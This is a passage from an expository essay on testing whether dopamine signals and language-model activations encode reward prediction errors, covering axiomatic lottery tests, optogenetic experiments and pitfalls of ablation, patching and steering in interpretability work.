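If the true learning rate is 0.2 and the researchers assume 0.7, the correlation is still 0.91. Even with one rate near 0 and the other at 1, it is 0.71. This helps researchers who only want to locate a signal in the brain. But a learner with a rate near zero hardly updates its prediction, so its prediction errors are the rewards minus a constant. As α₂ goes to zero, the formula becomes √((2 − α₁)/2), which is the correlation between reward and the prediction errors of a learner with rate α₁. When α₁ is 0.2, this correlation is 0.95.

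Results from real brain scans matched the formula's predictions. Wilson and Niv reanalysed data from 16 people who chose between options with fixed payoffs. For most of them, the best and worst learning rates differed by less than 2 in log likelihood, a gap that statisticians usually call "barely worth mentioning". In a second experiment, with payoffs that drifted over time, the interpretation depended on the assumed learning rate. Activity in part of the prefrontal cortex correlated significantly with prediction errors under low rates and with value under higher ones. Wilson and Niv recommend tasks that make prediction errors and value easier to distinguish, and suggest requiring a supposed error signal to correlate with each component of the prediction error.

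The researcher also has to choose a scale for reward. Stauffer, Lak and Schultz (2014), in *Dopamine Reward Prediction Error Responses Reflect Marginal Utility*, gave two monkeys small, medium and large gambles in which the better outcome was always 0.15 ml of juice above the average. The three prediction errors were therefore identical in millilitres, but the neurons responded about twice as strongly in the medium gamble (an effect size of 1.4, against 0.7 and 0.6). Their responses would not have matched a prediction-error curve calculated in millilitres.

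The dopamine neurons' responses to the better outcomes followed the slope of the monkeys' utility curve, which is how much each extra bit of juice was worth to them. Stauffer and colleagues had worked out this curve from the monkeys' choices, and it also predicted how the monkeys valued 12 new gambles, so the scale wasn't just chosen to fit the neural responses. A study that treats "5 points" in a prompt as worth exactly 5 to a language model assumes that value matches the stated amount, an assumption Stauffer and colleagues avoided.

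Dopamine responses also adjust to the spread of possible rewards. Schultz reports that the larger of two equally likely rewards produced the same burst even when reward sizes differed tenfold between gambles. This happened because the neurons' response was proportional to the error divided by the standard deviation. The advantage formula used to train DeepSeek-R1 also divides by the standard deviation. So a signal could be a prediction error on another scale even if it doesn't match the raw errors. The axiomatic tests avoid this problem because they don't depend on a particular scale or learning rate.

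### Ramps towards an expected reward

In the standard model, a well-trained animal makes no prediction errors between the cue and the reward, so its dopamine should stay flat as it approaches food it fully expects. *Prolonged dopamine signalling in striatum signals proximity and value of distant rewards* (Howe, Tierney and colleagues, 2013) reports that dopamine often rose instead as rats ran through a maze for chocolate milk. The measurements came from the striatum, a region that receives much of the brain's dopamine. Dopamine climbed steadily as the rats neared the goal in 75% of sessions in the lower, inner part of the striatum, and in 42% in the upper, outer part.

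The dopamine ramps looked like a value signal. Over 2,273 trials, their peak was unrelated to how long the run took (r = 0.0004), whereas a signal that tracked elapsed time would have peaked higher on slower runs. Ramps were larger on the way to larger rewards, and when the experimenters swapped the two rewards, the larger ramp switched sides too. When a rat paused halfway, its dopamine held steady or dipped slightly, whereas a TD error should vanish because the rat is getting no closer to the reward. Howe and colleagues suggested that the ramps keep an animal motivated on a long journey.

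Gershman (2014) replied in *Dopamine Ramps Are a Consequence of Reward Prediction Errors* that TD errors can ramp too if value rises with the square of closeness to the goal. For example, if the values along a corridor are 0, 1, 4, 9 and 16, and γ is 1, the errors on successive steps are 1, 3, 5 and 7. An ordinary TD learner would remove these errors by raising its estimates for the earlier positions. The errors can last if something prevents this correction, such as the learner having only one adjustable weight for the whole corridor.

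The reply shows that ramps don't refute the prediction-error account, but also how flexible that account is. With no reward along the way and γ at 1, the TD error is just V′ − V, so any signal is the TD error of a value function equal to the signal's running total. Calling a ramp a TD error therefore tells us little unless something other than the signal limits what V can be.

*A Unified Framework for Dopamine Signals across Timescales* (Kim, Malik and colleagues, 2020) tested whether dopamine activity tracks value or TD error. Mice moved through a virtual corridor with a reward at the end, and on some trials they were suddenly teleported forward. A value signal should rise to the level of the new position and stay there, while a TD error signal should spike at the jump and then return to the ramp. Dopamine activity spiked, which is stronger evidence for TD error than a high correlation on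 ordinary runs would be, because the two accounts predicted different responses to the jump.

Nobody has settled why the ramps occur. In *Dopamine ramps as a normative consequence of dual-process control*, Priestley and Akam (2026) propose that the brain has two sources of value, one learned from past errors and one inferred from a model of the surroundings. In their theory, the inferred values contribute to the estimate of what comes next but not to the prediction subtracted from it, so an error can remain even on a familiar route.

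### Errors when the amount of reward is as expected

Other findings suggest that dopamine signals something broader than errors about reward. Suppose a rat expects one flavour of milk and gets another that it likes just as much. The reward prediction error is zero, but Dudhabhate and Costa cite several experiments in which dopamine neurons responded to such changes. They also cite evidence that when a particular food loses its appeal, the dopamine response to it shrinks at once. A basic TD learner would have to experience the less appealing food before updating its predictions.

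Defenders of the TD account can explain these results by proposing that the brain runs several value functions in parallel. If one tracks chocolate and another tracks vanilla, replacing expected chocolate with vanilla produces a negative error in the first and a positive error in the second, even though the total value hasn't changed. Recordings do show variety among dopamine neurons. In *Dopamine error signal to actively cope with lack of expected reward* (2023), some neurons in rats fired more when an expected reward didn't arrive and less when an unexpected one did, the reverse of the usual pattern.

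Learning without any reward is harder to explain with reward-prediction errors. In a procedure called sensory preconditioning, an animal first encounters two neutral stimuli together, for instance a tone and a light. Later the light alone is paired with food, and the animal then responds to the tone as well. It must have learned the link between the tone and the light in the first stage, when there was no reward or value and every TD error was zero. Dudhabhate and Costa count the evidence that dopamine is involved in this kind of learning among the strongest challenges to the reward-prediction account.

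Gershman (2017) tries to keep the account by proposing that the dopamine system computes a probability distribution over future reward instead of a single estimate. The distribution also captures the learner's uncertainty, which helps explain why sensory preconditioning affects dopamine responses. Others conclude that dopamine signals prediction errors in general, including errors about reward. *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains* (Costa et al., 2025) defends this view.

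The general account matters for language models because they learn by predicting text. A feature that becomes active at an unexpected "You get 5 points" may be responding to the unexpected words. To check, an experimenter could keep the number of points as expected but change the wording, say to "Five points have been added". A reward prediction error should stay at zero, while a general prediction error should rise. The experimenter could also compare equally surprising gains and losses, since a signal that measures only the amount of surprise would rise for both.

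### Looking back from the reward

Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022) offer a more radical alternative in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*. In the TD account, an animal learns forwards, predicting at each cue how much reward will follow. The paper proposes that it learns backwards. When something important happens, the animal works out what tends to come before it. The two directions can give very different probabilities. If only half of the tones are followed by juice, but juice never comes without a tone, the forward probability is 50% and the backward probability is 100%.

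Jeong and colleagues propose that dopamine marks events that are worth tracing to a cause. Such a signal often looks like a reward prediction error, because unexpected rewards are also the ones that still lack an explanation. But the two theories make different predictions when an animal gets sugar water at random times. As the animal learns to expect sugar water in that place, its prediction errors should, if anything, shrink. Jeong and colleagues predicted that the dopamine response would instead grow with experience, and they found that it did in mice.

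Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025) tested the same theory in *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*. They taught mice that an odour predicts water, then gave extra water between trials. The dopamine response to the odour shrank when the extra water came without warning, but stayed the same when a second odour came before the extra water. In both cases, the first odour came before a smaller share of the rewards, so a learner that only looks back from rewards to earlier cues should have responded the same way in both.

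A TD model explains the difference if it also assigns a value to the time between trials. Unannounced water makes waiting more valuable, so the first odour is a smaller improvement. This is good evidence against the causal theory as Jeong and colleagues formulated it. But it doesn't account for the growing response to random rewards, and the TD model succeeded only with a suitable description of the waiting period.

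In May 2026, Dudhabhate and Costa called the resemblance between dopamine signals and reward prediction errors one of the most replicated findings in neuroscience. They also think the field is probably moving to a new paradigm that will either improve the TD framework considerably or abandon it. Costa is a party to this dispute, and other researchers, such as Priestley and Akam, still expect to repair the framework. Both sides can accept the 1997 recordings. Dudhabhate and Costa point out that dopamine mostly follows a simple TD model in tasks that such a model can solve, but departs from it in more complicated ones.

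## What do the axioms of reward prediction error test?

The correlation between a signal and prediction errors depends on the learning rule, learning rate and reward scale the researcher chooses. *Dopamine, Reward Prediction Error, and Economics* (Caplin and Dean, 2008) describes a test of the hypothesis that requires none of these choices. The experimenter offers a lottery with known odds, records the signal when the prize arrives, and checks whether any assignment of rewards and expectations would make that signal a reward prediction error.

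The axiomatic approach comes from economics, where nobody can observe utility directly, so researchers ask whether any utility scale could fit a person's choices. *Axiomatic Models in Economics and Neuroscience* (Dean, 2010) contrasts this with the usual practice in neuroscience of testing one model from a large class. Dean's example is a 2003 brain-scanning study by O'Doherty and colleagues, which used people's ratings of fruit juices as the reward and a TD learner's estimates as the prediction. If the brain activity hadn't matched, the hypothesis could still have been right, because the ratings might have mismeasured the reward.

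### Three conditions on a signal

Write S(z, p) for the strength of the signal when prize z arrives from lottery p. The signal counts as a reward prediction error if there are numbers r(z), for how rewarding each prize is, and b(p), for how much reward the system expects from each lottery, such that

S(z, p) = F(r(z), b(p))

F must rise with the reward r and fall with the expectation b. If a lottery is certain to pay z, b must equal r(z). F must also give the same result whenever the reward equals the expectation. These conditions don't require F to be a subtraction or b to be an average.

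Any such signal obeys three axioms.

1. Prizes keep their order across lotteries. If z gives a stronger signal than w from one lottery, it also does so from any other lottery that can pay both: S(z, p) > S(w, p) ⇒ S(z, q) > S(w, q).

2. Lotteries keep their order across prizes. If z gives a stronger signal from p than from q, so does any other prize that both can pay: S(z, p) > S(z, q) ⇒ S(w, p) > S(w, q).

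3. Fully expected prizes all give the same signal: S(z, sure z) = S(w, sure w).

Dean draws the axioms as a graph of the signal against the chance of winning, with one line for wins and one for losses. The lines mustn't cross, they must slope the same way, and the win line at 100% must be level with the loss line at 0%.

Suppose a player can win 5 points or lose 5. A 25% chance of winning is worth −2.5 points on average, and a 75% chance is worth +2.5. The table gives the strength of several possible signals for each outcome.

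| Signal | Win at 25% | Loss at 25% | Win at 75% | Loss at 75% | Sure win | Sure loss | Axioms broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward prediction error | 7.5 | −2.5 | 2.5 | −7.5 | 0 | 0 | None |
| Absolute surprise (the error without its sign) | 7.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 and 2 |
| Surprisal of the outcome, in bits | 2 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 and 2 |
| Raw reward | 5 | −5 | 5 | −5 | 5 | −5 | 3 |
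| Reward minus half the expectation | 6.25 | −3.75 | 3.75 | −6.25 | 2.5 | −2.5 | 3 |
| Win or loss, only when the outcome was in doubt | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | None |

Surprisal is −log₂ of an outcome's probability, and for a language model it measures how unexpected a token was. Like absolute surprise, it is higher for a win than for a loss when the chance of winning is 25%, but lower when the chance is 75%, which violates axiom 1. Raw reward doesn't depend on the lottery, so it never meets the "if" part of axiom 2 and can't violate that axiom. Raw reward fails the test only because a sure win and a sure loss give different signals.

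The fifth row shows why sure prizes are worth including. If the player plays the two uncertain lotteries equally often, reward minus half the expectation has a correlation of 0.96 with the true prediction error. Few experiments could distinguish the two signals by correlation, but adding sure prizes does.

The signal in the last row reflects whether the outcome was in doubt, but not what the odds were. It still passes because, formally, it is the prediction error of a learner that can't tell a 25% chance from a 75% one. A signal that never changes also passes, since it never meets the "if" part of axioms 1 and 2. *Neural Representation of Economic Parameters by Dopamine Release* (Hart, 2012) therefore requires a signal to satisfy these axioms "strongly", by actually differing between prizes and between lotteries.

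Hart also notes that the axioms don't specify the direction of the order. If we reverse every sign in the first row, the resulting signal rises with disappointment and still passes. A prediction error about the length of the word that names the prize would also pass. Passing therefore doesn't show which prize the system treats as better, or even that it is predicting reward.

### Two prizes and more than two

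Dean's *Neuroeconomics Lecture 1* states the theorem that, with exactly two prizes, a signal satisfies all three axioms if and only if it has a representation of the kind above. In that case, testing the axioms tests every reward-prediction-error model at once.

With more prizes, a signal can satisfy all three axioms and still not be a prediction error, because some comparisons never take place. Take three lotteries, one paying 10 or 0, one paying 10 or 5, and one paying 5 or 0. Suppose that:

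- the prize of 10 gives a stronger signal from "10 or 0" than from "10 or 5"
- the prize of 5 gives a stronger signal from "10 or 5" than from "5 or 0"
- the prize of 0 gives a stronger signal from "5 or 0" than from "10 or 0".

A stronger signal for the same prize means a lower expectation. So the expectation for "10 or 0" must be lower than for "10 or 5", which must be lower than for "5 or 0", which must be lower than for "10 or 0". These can't all hold, but axiom 2 doesn't rule out this cycle because no two of these lotteries share both prizes.

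Caplin and Dean, in *The Neuroeconomic Theory of Learning* (2007), rule out such circles by adding two technical conditions. The signal must change smoothly with the odds, and if two prizes ever give different signals, the gap between those signals mustn't shrink towards zero in other lotteries. An experiment with a handful of lotteries can't verify these conditions, so a researcher who uses three or more prizes should check the data directly for circles.

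Even if the data satisfy every axiom, they determine only the order of rewards. Any transformation of r and b that preserves order fits the data equally well. Caplin and Dean point out that neuroscientists often interpret a larger dopamine response as a larger difference in reward, and that this requires much stronger assumptions.

The scale of the signal can be chosen freely, but it has to be the same in every lottery. Dopamine neurons seem to break this rule, since their responses shrink when the possible rewards are more spread out. Suppose a signal equals the prediction error divided by the standard deviation of the lottery. In a lottery with an even chance of +5 or −5, those prizes give signals of 1 and −1. In a lottery that pays +15, +5, −5 or −15 with equal probability, the same two prizes give 0.45 and −0.45. The narrow lottery gives the higher signal for +5 but the lower one for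 −5, which breaks axiom 2. Most people would still call this signal a prediction error. A failure that appears only between narrow and wide lotteries is therefore weaker evidence against a prediction error than one that appears when only the odds change.

### Brain signals that passed and failed

*Dopamine and Reward Prediction Error* (Caplin, 2010) describes an experiment that Caplin ran with Dean, Paul Glimcher and Robb Rutledge. Volunteers in a brain scanner chose between lotteries that gave them a 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% chance of winning $5 and otherwise lost them $5. The scanner measured blood oxygen in the nucleus accumbens, part of the striatum. The researchers pooled 2,975 trials from 12 people as though they came from one person, and estimated the average response to each prize from each lottery.

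All three axioms held. But when the researchers looked at earlier and later parts of the response separately, they found that it might combine two signals with different delays and sizes. The sum of two signals can satisfy the axioms even if neither signal does so alone. For example, one group of neurons might carry raw reward and another the expectation with its sign reversed. Each would break axiom 3, but their sum would be a perfect prediction error, and a scanner that blurs activity over about two seconds may record only the sum.

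Rutledge, Dean and colleagues (2010), in *Testing the reward prediction error hypothesis with an axiomatic model*, also found that activity in the anterior insula, a region deep in the side of the brain, violated the axioms. This rules out the hypothesis for that region, however reward and expectation are defined. A poor correlation would not have ruled it out, because a different learning rate might have fit better. Rutledge and colleagues suggest that the insula may instead encode salience, meaning how much an outcome stands out, whether it is good or bad.

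Faster measurements help with blurred signals. In *An MEG signature corresponding to an axiomatic model of reward prediction error*, Talmi, Fuentemilla and colleagues (2012) recorded the brain's magnetic field while 17 people gambled for £1 at a time. About 200 milliseconds after the outcome, the recordings showed separate signals for whether the person had won and how probable the outcome had been. A signal that met the axioms emerged at around 320 milliseconds.

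Talmi and colleagues also examined an electrical response called the feedback-related negativity, which researchers calculate as the difference between the responses to bad and good outcomes. Many studies had found that this difference grows when outcomes are unexpected. But it can grow even if the odds affect only the response to wins, and axiom 2 requires the odds to affect the responses to wins and losses alike. The difference was clear in their data, but the separate win and loss responses didn't satisfy the axioms.

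None of these methods measures dopamine itself. Hart, Rutledge, Glimcher and Paul Phillips measured it with six electrodes in the nucleus accumbens of four rats. The rats pressed levers for food. A "rich" lever gave four pellets 75% of the time and one pellet otherwise, and a "poor" lever had the odds reversed. Later, each lever gave a fixed number of pellets.

| Axiom | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
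| 1 | Four pellets against one, from the same lever | Dopamine higher for four pellets in 12 of 12 cases |
| 2 | The same prize from the poor lever and the rich one | Higher from the poor lever in 10 of 12 cases |
| 3 | Four pellets against one, both fully expected | Higher for four pellets in 4 of 6 cases |

Chance alone would produce 10 or more out of 12 about 2% of the time. This assumes the 12 cases are independent, which is doubtful because they come from four animals.

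The result also depends on timing. Hart averaged dopamine over a 1.1-second window centred two seconds after the reward, because that was when dopamine had peaked after the rats got unannounced pellets before the sessions. Choosing the window from separate recordings was good practice, but when Hart later tried 118 windows, only those centred at 2.0 or 2.1 seconds met the same standard on both of the first two axioms, and some earlier and later windows violated the third. The result therefore shows only that dopamine release in this task carried a signal that behaved as a reward prediction error about two seconds after the reward.

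Researchers still use the method. *Psychophysiological Outcome Responses in Human Pavlovian Fear Conditioning* (2026) prefers it to regression partly because brain responses aren't proportional to prediction errors.

### Testing outcome and expectation separately

Some tasks have no sure prizes, so researchers can't apply the third axiom. They can still check that the signal rises with the outcome and falls with the expectation. Stenner, Rutledge and colleagues (2015), in *No unified reward prediction error in local field potentials*, made this check in epilepsy patients who had electrodes in the nucleus accumbens for medical reasons. The patients accepted or refused gambles with equal chances of a gain and a loss.

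At even odds, the prediction error always has the same sign as the outcome. A gamble to win 100 cents or lose 50 has an expected value of 25 cents, so a win produces an error of +75 and a loss produces an error of −75. A signal that distinguishes only gains from losses will therefore correlate well with the error. Stenner and colleagues found signals that correlated with prediction errors in all five patients with usable recordings. They then fitted those signals to three variables at once: whether the patient won or lost, the amount, and the gamble's expected value.

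The electrical responses to the outcome reflected whether the patient won or lost, with no significant effect of the amount or of the gamble's prior worth. One patient had a fast rhythm that rose with the amount and fell with the expectation. However, he didn't seem to weigh the gambles when choosing, since he accepted 77% of those with a positive average payoff and 75% of those with a negative one. Five patients are too few to show that the signal is absent from people in general.

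Testing only whether a signal rises with the outcome and falls with the expectation is more lenient than testing the axioms. A signal equal to reward minus half the expectation would pass. To exclude it, researchers need to either include prizes that are certain or require the two effects to be equal in size.

### Noise and equality

Taken literally, the axioms fail after one bad measurement. Dean suggests a method from economics that finds the largest subset of the data satisfying the axioms and compares its size with what random data would achieve. In an experiment by Choi and colleagues (2007), only 22 of 93 people made perfectly consistent choices. A strict test would have called the other 71 irrational and missed the main result, which was that 91 of the 93 were more consistent than 95% of simulated random choosers.

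Axiom 3 has the opposite problem, because noise makes it easier to pass. It states an equality, and researchers usually accept it when they fail to find a difference. With six electrodes, a simple count could reach the usual 5% threshold only if all six showed a difference in the same direction, since five or more out of six happens by chance 11% of the time. Hart also compared the averages and again found no significant difference, but with so few electrodes the test could have missed a moderate one. Talmi and colleagues made the axiom a little harder to pass by using a lenient threshold to detect differences between sure wins and sure losses, then discarding any signal that showed one.

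A better approach is to decide beforehand what difference would be too small to matter. If the signal differs by 4 units between wins and losses in an uncertain lottery, researchers might require the whole 95% confidence interval for its difference between sure prizes to lie between −0.4 and 0.4. A noisy experiment would then fail to establish equality, rather than pass because it found no significant difference.

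Measuring a signal, however precisely, does not show what the signal does. Hart says the rat experiment leaves open whether dopamine causes learning, and that testing this would require silencing or stimulating dopamine neurons as the reward arrives.

### A lottery test for language models

The method suits language models well because an experimenter can write the odds and the outcome into the prompt. For example, the experimenter could write that each round ends with one of two made-up words, that "zor" earns 5 points and "kem" loses 5, and that zor has a 25% chance in this round, then end the prompt with "The result is zor". The signal is the model's activation vector at the last word, projected onto one candidate direction. The activity of a single sparse-autoencoder feature would work equally well.

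Made-up words are useful because the word "win" already has associations. In half of the prompts, zor should mean losing points and kem should mean gaining them, with the meanings swapped in the other half, so that any effect of the words themselves cancels out. Each word should be a single token, or the model may predict the result before the word is complete.

Researchers should choose the direction, layer and position using different data from the test data, because a wide enough search over dozens of layers and thousands of features will find something that passes by luck. They can search with half of the prompts and test with the other half, which should use new words and new odds. Running the same prompt again adds almost no information, because the model computes nearly the same activations each time, so the sample size is the number of different words, wordings and payoffs.

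Before attributing a failure to the signal, the experimenter should check that the model takes the odds into account. Hart's rats chose the rich lever 72% of the time, so they could evidently tell the levers apart. A model should likewise pick the better lottery when it has a choice. The experimenter should also check the model's next-token probabilities. If the prompt gives zor a 25% chance but the model gives it 60%, the surprisal in the table should be calculated from 60%.

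Testing with two prizes isn't quite enough for a language model. Suppose the network computes a token's surprisal (how unexpected it is) and gives it a plus sign for wins and a minus sign for losses. In the table's example, this produces 2, −0.42, 0.42 and −2 for the uncertain outcomes and 0 for the sure ones, which strongly satisfies every axiom. Next-token training favors tracking how predictable tokens are, so signed surprisal is a serious alternative explanation to reward prediction error.

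A third prize can expose it. Let the prizes be 10, 5 and 0 points, with these two lotteries:

| | Chance of 10 | Chance of 5 | Chance of 0 | Signed surprisal of 10 and 5 | Prediction error for 10 and 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery A | 12.5% | 25% | 62.5% | 3 and 2 | 7.5 and 2.5 |
| Lottery B | 25% | 12.5% | 62.5% | 2 and 3 | 6.875 and 1.875 |

Both 10 and 5 are better than expected in either lottery. Signed surprisal is higher for 10 in lottery A but higher for 5 in lottery B, so it violates axiom 1. The prediction error is higher for 10 in both lotteries.

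Reversing the scoring can show whether a signal that satisfies the axioms tracks reward or just the number of points. If the prompt says that the lowest total wins, as in golf, a signal about how well the player is doing should reverse its ranking of outcomes, while an error in predicting the number of points should not change. Both signals would satisfy the axioms under either rule, so distinguishing them requires this separate comparison.

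Axiom 3 will probably be the hardest for a language model to meet, because the model may need to remember a win to continue the text sensibly, even when the win was certain. A direction that marks good results would behave like raw reward. A direction that mixes raw reward with prediction error would look convincing in every uncertain lottery and fail only on sure prizes, so a test without sure prizes would miss the most likely failure.

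Another version could examine learning within the prompt. Dean shows that lotteries with fixed odds can't test a learning model whose predictions are free to change from one trial to the next, because such a model can fit any pattern. The data must therefore include the history of earlier prizes. Dean sketches a prediction that a better earlier prize should lower the present response, and should lower it less the further back it lies.

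For a TD learner with γ = 0, α = 0.5 and a starting estimate of zero, the prediction after two results x₁ and x₂ is 0.25x₁ + 0.5x₂. Changing the second result from 0 to 4 points lowers the next error by 2, and the same change to the first result lowers it by 1. If a model gave every past result equal weight, its next error would fall by 2 in both cases. It would still be computing prediction errors, but not with a fixed learning rate.

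## What do causal tests add, and what can they miss?

Optogenetics let neuroscientists test whether animals learn from dopamine signals. The technique uses a virus to make chosen neurons produce a light-sensitive protein, so a laser can switch those neurons on or off through a thin fibre in the brain.

### Standing in for the error

*A Causal Link Between Prediction Errors, Dopamine Neurons and Learning* (Steinberg, Keiflin and colleagues, 2013) combined optogenetics with the blocking procedure. Rats first learned that a sound meant sugar water. For the next four days, a flashing light accompanied the sound, and the same sugar water followed. Because the sound already predicted the sugar, its arrival should have produced no prediction error, and the rats should have had no reason to learn about the light. In one group, a laser activated dopamine neurons whenever the sugar arrived. A day later,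 the researchers showed the rats the light alone, with no sugar or laser.

On the first showing, these rats spent more time at the sugar port than either of two control groups, one that had received its laser pulses between trials and one that lacked the gene needed to produce the light-sensitive protein. Over all three showings, the difference between groups narrowly missed significance (p = 0.055), so the evidence rests largely on one trial per rat. A second experiment, in which the researchers stopped giving sugar, supports the finding. Rats normally lost interest in the cue, but stimulation at the moment the sugar was due slowed that loss, and the effect persisted the next day without the laser.

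Chang, Esber and colleagues (2016), in *Brief optogenetic inhibition of dopamine neurons mimics endogenous negative reward prediction errors*, tested the opposite sign, a negative prediction error. In the design described in *The Dopamine Prediction Error*, rats learned that each of two cues predicted one food pellet, then saw both cues together and got two pellets. The error was 2 − (1 + 1) = 0, so their response to the cues should not have changed. But when the researchers briefly silenced dopamine neurons as the pellets arrived, both cues became less effective at drawing the rats to food. The same happens without silencing the neurons when the two cues together bring only one pellet, an error of −1.

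The laser in the blocking experiment might have worked as a second reward. If sugar with stimulation was better than sugar alone, the rats would have had an ordinary prediction error, which some other part of the brain could have computed. But when Steinberg and colleagues paired stimulation with one of two flavours of sugar water, the rats didn't come to prefer that flavour.

Usypchuk, Maes and colleagues (2022), in *Rewarding Value or Prediction Error*, tested the idea more directly by stimulating rats in both phases of a blocking experiment. Suppose food is worth 1 and the stimulation 0.5. If the stimulation acts as a reward, the old cue comes to predict 1.5 in the first phase. The rats get the same 1.5 in the second phase, so they should learn little about the new cue, which is the normal blocking effect. If the stimulation acts as a prediction error, the researchers argued, rats can't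 come to expect it, so they should learn about the new cue. The rats did learn about it, while three comparison groups showed normal blocking.

This argument needs an assumption about how the stimulation combines with the natural error. If it simply adds an amount c, then

δ + c = (r + c) + γV(s′) − V(s)

The right-hand side is the error for a reward that is larger by c, so the old cue's value would rise to 1.5, the natural error would become −0.5, and the stimulation would only cancel that error. The hypotheses make different predictions if the stimulation holds the error at a positive level whatever the animal predicts. A laser that forces neurons to fire may do roughly that. Schultz (2024), in *A dopamine mechanism for reward maximization*, reports that dopamine neurons fire less when an expected stimulation doesn't come, as they do when expected juice doesn't come. This fits both hypotheses,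 because the stimulation raises the prediction under both.

### What kind of error?

In TD learning, the burst of firing at a cue that predicts reward is also a prediction error, but many people describe it as the prediction itself. Maes (2020) distinguished these possibilities by silencing dopamine neurons in 16 rats at the start of a cue, A, that already predicted food.

In one experiment, a new sound came before A, without food. Rats normally learn to respond to such a sound, but they responded less if the laser had silenced their dopamine neurons as A began. Both hypotheses predict this result, because removing the rat's prediction at A also removes the error there.

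The other experiment used blocking. Rats received A and a new cue X together before food, again with the neurons silenced as A began. If the burst carries the prediction, silencing it should make the food surprising, with an error of 1 − 0 = 1, and the rats should learn about X. If the burst is only an error, the prediction should survive, giving an error of 1 − 1 = 0 at the food, and learning about X should stay blocked, which is what happened. An experiment with sixteen rats can't rule out a small effect, but the two results together support the error hypothesis much better than either would alone.

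Sharpe, Batchelor and colleagues (2020), in *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning*, tested what rats learn from the dopamine signal. They used a blocking design without reward. Rats learned that cue A comes before cue X, then saw A and a new cue C together before X. Since A already predicted X, the rats should have learned nothing about C. The researchers stimulated dopamine neurons as X began, and paired X with food only later.

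When C then appeared alone, the stimulated rats checked the food port more than they did for a control cue. They had apparently learned that C leads to X and worked out that food might follow. They would also press a lever more to make X appear than to make the control cue appear, but they wouldn't do this for C. A basic TD error would have given C value of its own.

The first experiment stimulated only eight rats, and a few bursts of dopamine may add too little value to detect. A second experiment stimulated 14 rats with more bursts, in a design where the two accounts predict opposite results. Rats that see two neutral cues together too many times later respond less to the first one. A signal that strengthens the link between the cues should therefore reduce responding, while added value should increase it. The stimulation removed the usual response. In Keiflin (2019), stimulation also helped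 rats learn the sensory features of a coming reward. So a signal can pass the blocking test even when animals learn more from it than how much reward to expect.

Some researchers doubt that dopamine's main role is in learning. Bakhurin, Hughes and colleagues (2025), in *Dopamine dynamics during stimulus-reward learning in mice can be explained by performance*, found that manipulating dopamine neurons changed how hard mice pushed in real time but did not affect learning. Hennig, Burrell and colleagues (2026), in *Phasic dopamine drives conditioned responding beyond its role in learning*, argue from data and modelling that dopamine affects both learning and current behaviour. How experimenters deliver the stimulation may also matter. In the classic self-stimulation experiments, it arrives after the animal has completed an action (Millard, 2022).

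Steinberg and colleagues' delayed test was useful because an immediate effect on movement can't easily explain what rats did a day after the laser stimulation. But the result can be interpreted another way. *The Dopamine Prediction Error* notes a theory that blocked animals learn about the new cue but don't show it, and in some experiments responding to the new cue recovered after the old cue had repeatedly appeared without reward.

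Researchers have also used interventions to look for the source of the error. In *Reward-learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit*, Mesa (2026) reports that Naoshige Uchida's team at Harvard stimulated neurons in the striatum that connect to dopamine neurons. The dopamine neurons fired and then, after a short delay, went quieter, even in mice with no training on the task. Because of that delay, the circuit subtracts its recent input from its present input, much as the TD formula subtracts V(s) from V(s′). A critic of the TD account told Mesa that the result doesn't "totally rule out" the rival causal theory.

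The best of these experiments set a standard for tests of language models. An artificial signal should produce learning where there would otherwise be none. The learning should be about the cues present when the signal occurs, its direction should match the signal's sign, and it should last after the intervention stops. A drop in task performance when researchers delete a signal is much weaker evidence.

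### How interventions on language models mislead

The simplest intervention is zero ablation, but zero isn't necessarily a neutral value. Language models often have a few coordinates in the residual stream that are far larger than the rest and barely change between texts. Most models also divide the residual stream vector by the root mean square of its coordinates before each layer processes it.

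Suppose a vector has 8,192 coordinates, of which one is 200 and the others are all 1 or −1. Its typical size is

√((8,191 + 200²) / 8,192) ≈ 2.43

Setting the large coordinate to zero reduces this to about 1. Every other coordinate then reaches the next layer 2.4 times larger than before, so the intervention changes that layer's entire input. If the large coordinate varied between 199 and 201 with the model's chance of success, a probe might identify it as a "value neuron", and zeroing it could severely damage the model's reasoning for reasons unrelated to value. Zeroing a random 1% of the coordinates would be a poor control, because the sample would miss the large one 99 times out of 100.

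Mean ablation replaces the coordinate with its average, here 200, which removes the variation but preserves the scale. But the average can be a value the model never produces. If a feature is +1 when a solution is going well and −1 when it is going badly, its average of 0 may not correspond to anything later layers can use. The other coordinates also keep their old values, so they may conflict with the replaced one, or the model may recover the missing quantity from them.

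Activation patching copies activations from one run of the model into another, so the inserted values are ones the model produced itself. The prompts for the two runs differ in one respect, such as whether the last round earned 5 points or none. Copying a whole vector transfers everything that differs between the prompts, including the identity of the word "5". Copying only the part along one direction is more selective but can create an effect that never occurs naturally.

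To see how, let a and b be two perpendicular directions of length 1. Activity along a varies with reward, but no later layer reads it. Activity along b changes the model's choices, but has nothing to do with reward. Suppose a researcher's method finds the direction halfway between them, v = (a + b)/√2. If two prompts differ by an amount d along a, copying the part along v changes the activations by

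(d/√2) · v = (d/2)a + (d/2)b

The swap changes the model's choice because it moves the activations along b. The model therefore seems to use a representation of reward to choose, but in normal use reward doesn't change the activations along b. Copying the whole vector reveals the mistake, because it moves the activations only along a and doesn't change the choice. The truth probe in *Decodability is Not Causality* was a similar mixture.

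Steering can also push activations outside their normal range. If a model's activations normally lie between −2 and 3 along some direction, adding 20 tests the model in a state it never reaches by itself. The direction may also carry tone. Text that is going well tends to sound confident, so steering along a direction that separates good attempts from bad ones may make a model write "Great, that works!" With that sentence in its context, the model may stop checking its work, in which case steering has changed its behaviour through the style of the text. An experimenter can limit this effect by fixing the text and measuring only the model's probabilities for the next choice.

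### Controls

| Control | What it can detect |
|---|---|
| Random directions that match the model's natural variation | Effects that any similar disturbance would have |
| The same change in activation size for every direction | A stronger push, mistaken for a more important direction |
| Unrelated tasks, such as copying text or recalling a name | General damage |
| Directions for tone, certainty and length | Effects of style |
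| A critic trained to output value | A method too weak to find value where it certainly exists |
| An untrained model of the same design | A method that finds "value" anywhere |

In a space of 8,192 dimensions, a random direction has a cosine similarity of only about 0.01 with any given direction, so it will mostly miss the directions the model uses. A fairer comparison uses differences between the model's activations on pairs of ordinary sentences, scaled to the same length, because the activations vary in those directions during normal use.

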